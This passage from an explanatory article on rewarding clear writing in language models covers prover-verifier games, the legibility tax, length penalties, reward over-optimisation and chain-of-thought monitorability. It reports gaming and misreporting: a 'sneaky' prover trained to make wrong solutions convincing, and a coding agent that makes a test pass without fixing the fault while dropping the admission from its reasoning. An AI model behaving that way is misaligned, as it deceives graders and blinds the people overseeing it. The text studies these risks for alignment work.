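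| Wrong and unconvincing | −0.4 | −0.8 | −1 | −2 |

The gated reward ranks correct solutions above wrong ones, whether or not they are convincing. The signed relative reward trained better, even though it gives a correct but unconvincing solution a lower reward than a wrong but fairly convincing one. With the gated reward, the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool from one round to the next.

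Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the gate let the two roles develop different styles. Helpful solutions are mostly correct and sneaky ones mostly wrong, so a verifier that detects the sneaky style can predict correctness without checking any mathematics. With the gated reward, a very small classifier could tell the two roles apart throughout training. With the signed relative reward, it could tell them apart by the end of the first round, but its accuracy was close to chance in the last. The signed reward gives −1 to any solution less convincing than average, which probably kept both roles close to the style the verifier accepted.

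This is a hypothesis. The researchers tuned the mix of training data for the signed relative reward, reused it for the gated one, and did not test the gated version on people. The result is also weak evidence against a gate in ordinary clarity training, where there is no sneaky policy and the reward model usually stays fixed. A developer who keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's own answers should watch for the same problem.

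The researchers then tested whether solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check. Seventy-five contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a whole solution was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. The researchers excluded four who did no better than chance and reported 15,983 judgements. Contractors became slower and less accurate at checking solutions from the model trained only for correct answers, but faster and more accurate over the rounds at checking the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and were correct much more often.

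Solutions from the model trained for both clarity and correctness were still correct less often than those from the model trained only for correctness. This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that it reduced the share of problems solved from 80% to 60%.

The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch is much weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell in later rounds, but this may be because they grew tired of the task. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge the flaw and designed the main study to avoid it, with random assignment and a limit of four hours per person.

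The game worked with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A much smaller verifier led to repetitive nonsense, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. These results cover one set of fairly easy problems, each with a single numerical answer. The contractors were checking solutions, not learning from them, so the study doesn't show whether a pupil would learn more from these solutions.

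### A separate rewriting stage

Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overestimated how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write legibly, because their prover had to work out the answer in the same text that the verifier checked. They suggested training one model to find the answer and a second to turn its working into a readable justification.

Kim and Lee built a version of this. They trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, only to solve school mathematics problems, then froze it. A second copy, the translator, learned to rewrite the solutions so that a verifier could check them. It received a penalty of −2 whenever it changed the final answer. When the frozen model's answer was wrong, the translator still had to keep it, but the further its rewrite was above average in convincingness, the more reward it lost. This discouraged the translator from making mistakes look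 sound.

The frozen model solved 57.0% of the test problems and the translator's versions were correct on 56.9%, so rewriting barely reduced accuracy. A prover trained in the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that this prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. They did not test human readers, so their claim that the rewrites are more legible rests on the verifier's scores and their own impression that the text became shorter and better structured.

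Keeping a number unchanged is much easier than keeping every condition in medical advice. A rewriting model can drop the exception from the ibuprofen warning just as a single policy can. Using a separate rewriter makes the mistake easier to catch, because a checker can compare the rewrite with a fixed original. Training the rewriter also can't damage the model that supplies the facts. The same checked answer can be rewritten for patients and pharmacists if the rewriter's prompt describes the reader. However, this setup requires running a second model, and each answer takes longer.

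For questions that can be checked automatically, such as mathematics, a gate is probably the simplest choice. For medical advice, where accuracy scores are noisy, a separate rewriter is safer if the developer has the resources to compare its output with the original.

### What other rewards do to the prose

Training on other rewards changes a policy's prose even when the developer uses no clarity reward. Clark and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the dense writing in recent models. Rewards for correct answers in mathematics and code don't depend on whether anyone can follow the text, and length limits favour packing more into each word.

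In their comparison, text from leading models often used nouns as verbs, omitted "that", stacked three or more nouns, and gave inanimate subjects verbs such as "bites" or "swallows". To check whether the subject matter was responsible, the researchers translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. Most of the difficult features became less common. Translation tends to replace unusual wording in any text, but text from older Llama models changed little, so this tendency can't explain the whole difference. Among the open Olmo models, the effect was larger in the instruction-tuned version than in the pretrained one, and largest in the reasoning version.

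That pattern fits the idea that later training is responsible, and it fits the Anthropic engineer's account of why Claude's writing got worse. But Clark and colleagues could not observe how companies trained the leading models, so they tested the idea on a small one. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to turn lists of facts about an event into a single sentence, with this reward:

reward = correct × well-formed − λ × number of tokens

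Each of the first two terms is 1 or 0, and λ sets the penalty per token. Both "the book that the professor wrote" and "the book the professor wrote" counted as correct.

With no KL penalty, every length penalty tested made the model choose the version without "that" more than 98% of the time. People use both versions, and tend to keep "that" when the next words are harder to predict. The effect also spread to phrases that were not in the training examples, such as "sure the door was locked". Of four unrelated grammatical choices between a short and a long form, only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only without a KL penalty.

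A KL penalty slows this change but doesn't prevent it. In theory, full training multiplies the odds of choosing the shorter version by e^(λΔ/β), where λ is the length penalty per token, Δ is the number of tokens saved, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. With β at 0.04 and one token saved, a length penalty of 0.01 would raise the probability of choosing the shorter version from 50% to 56%, and a penalty of 0.1 would raise it to 92%.

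The experiment shows that a length penalty can make a model drop grammatical words such as "that". It doesn't show that this has happened in any leading model, and it didn't test readers. Still, a developer who wants brevity should probably avoid penalizing every token. *Distill Where the Student Goes* uses a length score that stays at its maximum up to 3,500 characters and then declines. Below that limit, leaving out "that" doesn't raise the score. The limit has to suit the question, though, or the policy may fill the extra space with repetition.

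Developers can also reverse the trend. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, and the uncertainty ranges did not overlap in eight comparisons. Clark and colleagues see this as a measurable improvement, but Anthropic has not published enough about its training to show which change produced it.

Training a model with rewards for mathematics and code can lead it to mix languages. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, describes early outputs that combined English, Chinese and Russian words. The developers translated a tenth of their English problems into six other languages and added 0.1 to the reward when the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. They report that the model then rarely switched languages and did as well as before on reasoning tasks. Using one language is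 much easier to reward than clarity, though, because a program can check it reliably.

### When the score rises and the writing gets worse

Training too hard on a reward model leads to over-optimisation, however the developer combines the rewards. Kirchner and colleagues produced it deliberately by giving a prover no role and rewarding it only for the verifier's score, not for correctness. They ended each round when fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. By then, most of its reward came from wrong solutions, even though the verifier had been trained to score correct ones higher.

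This happens because training favours whatever the reward model scores highly, including text it overrates. Suppose one answer in 10,000 from the starting policy ends with "That is all you need to know", and the reward model overrates this ending by one point. If the answers are otherwise equal and β is 0.1, full training multiplies the odds of that ending by e^10, or about 22,000, so it appears in about 69% of answers. A test set of 500 pairs would probably not have included it.

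Doubling β to 0.2 would limit the ending to about 1.5% of answers. But the KL penalty applies equally to good changes, so a rare way of explaining things that really is one point clearer would also stay rare. The developer has to choose how far to let the policy move, then check whether its answers have improved.

A simple stopping rule halts training when the KL divergence from the starting model passes a set limit. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used this rule when training small T5 models to answer factual questions. The rule needs no human judges, but it measures only how much the writing has changed. The paper's main finding was that the most accurate reward models did not produce the best policies. The evidence is thin, because other reward models judged the policies, and these were right only 70% to 78% of the time.

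Kirchner and colleagues say they know of no principled way to decide when to stop training for legibility. A developer training for clarity can use new readers' judgements to decide. In the invented example below, training pauses every 500 steps, and the policy answers 200 health questions it hasn't trained on. Patients compare each answer with the starting model's, and a pharmacist checks whether the new answer keeps any necessary exception.

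| Training steps | Average score gain | Preference predicted from the score | Patients' actual preference | Exceptions kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 96% |
| 500 | 0.9 | 71% | 64% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 82% | 69% | 93% |
| 1,500 | 2.1 | 89% | 67% | 84% |
| 2,000 | 2.8 | 94% | 58% | 71% |

The third column is a testable prediction from the Bradley-Terry formula. Actual preference normally falls slightly short of it because judges are inconsistent, but a growing shortfall means the reward model is getting worse at predicting what readers prefer. After 1,000 steps, the score keeps rising while patients' preference starts to fall. With 200 answers, the drop in exceptions to 93% could be chance, but the drop to 84% could not. The developer should keep the version from 1,000 steps, or the one from 500 if even a small loss of exceptions would be dangerous.

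One such check costs about $1,050, with five patients judging each pair at 45 cents a judgement and a pharmacist spending three minutes on each answer. Cheaper signs can show when to run an extra check. Answers to different questions may start to open with the same words, or sentence length may shift suddenly. Scores from a second reward model, trained on a separate set of judgements, may also start to diverge from those of the first. The developer should also confirm the chosen version's results on new questions, since the best of several results is partly due to luck.

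Adding judgements from these checks to the next reward model's training data can teach it to score the policy's new faults correctly. Kirchner and colleagues similarly added solutions from each over-optimised prover to the verifier's training data, and in later rounds the prover generally took longer to go wrong. But the flawed pilot showed no significant improvement in how well people could check the solutions, so training with a reward model that is harder to exploit does not necessarily produce clearer text.

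### Rewarding the answer and not the reasoning

Many current models work through a problem in a chain of thought before giving the final answer. This reasoning can be very hard to read, so a developer might want to apply the clarity reward to it as well.

The main argument against rewarding clarity in the chain of thought is that developers read it to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as deception. Suppose a coding agent writes that it will make a test pass without fixing the fault. If a grader lowers the reward for that sentence, the agent may learn to fix the fault, or it may learn to omit the sentence and still leave the fault unfixed. In the second case, clear, reassuring reasoning would mislead the monitor.

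Kirchner and colleagues similarly warn that training a chain of thought to be legible could limit a model's accuracy and make it more likely to hide its intentions. Their game rewarded the reasoning directly, which is partly why they proposed a separate rewriting model. They did not test whether the model hid its intentions.

It takes care to keep graders from seeing a model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines an OpenAI report which disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought in some of the training for recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which included evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitorability. OpenAI had also found that reinforcement learning did not appear to reduce monitorability much at the scale it used at the time. These findings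 make a single lapse less worrying, but they don't show that rewarding a model for readable reasoning would be harmless.

Magistral's language reward covers the model's reasoning, but it depends only on which language the model uses, so hiding a plan does not increase the reward. A clarity reward model's score also depends on the content, and could easily be lower for an awkward admission than for a smooth account that omits it.

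The developer should remove the chain of thought before passing the text to the clarity reward model. Even then, habits learned in the answer may spread to the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. To check for this, the developer can collect cases of known misbehaviour and compare how often a monitor that reads the reasoning catches it before and after clarity training.

To let users check a result, the model can explain how it follows in the final answer, where the clarity reward does apply. That explanation may not describe how the model actually reached the result, so the monitor still needs the original chain of thought.
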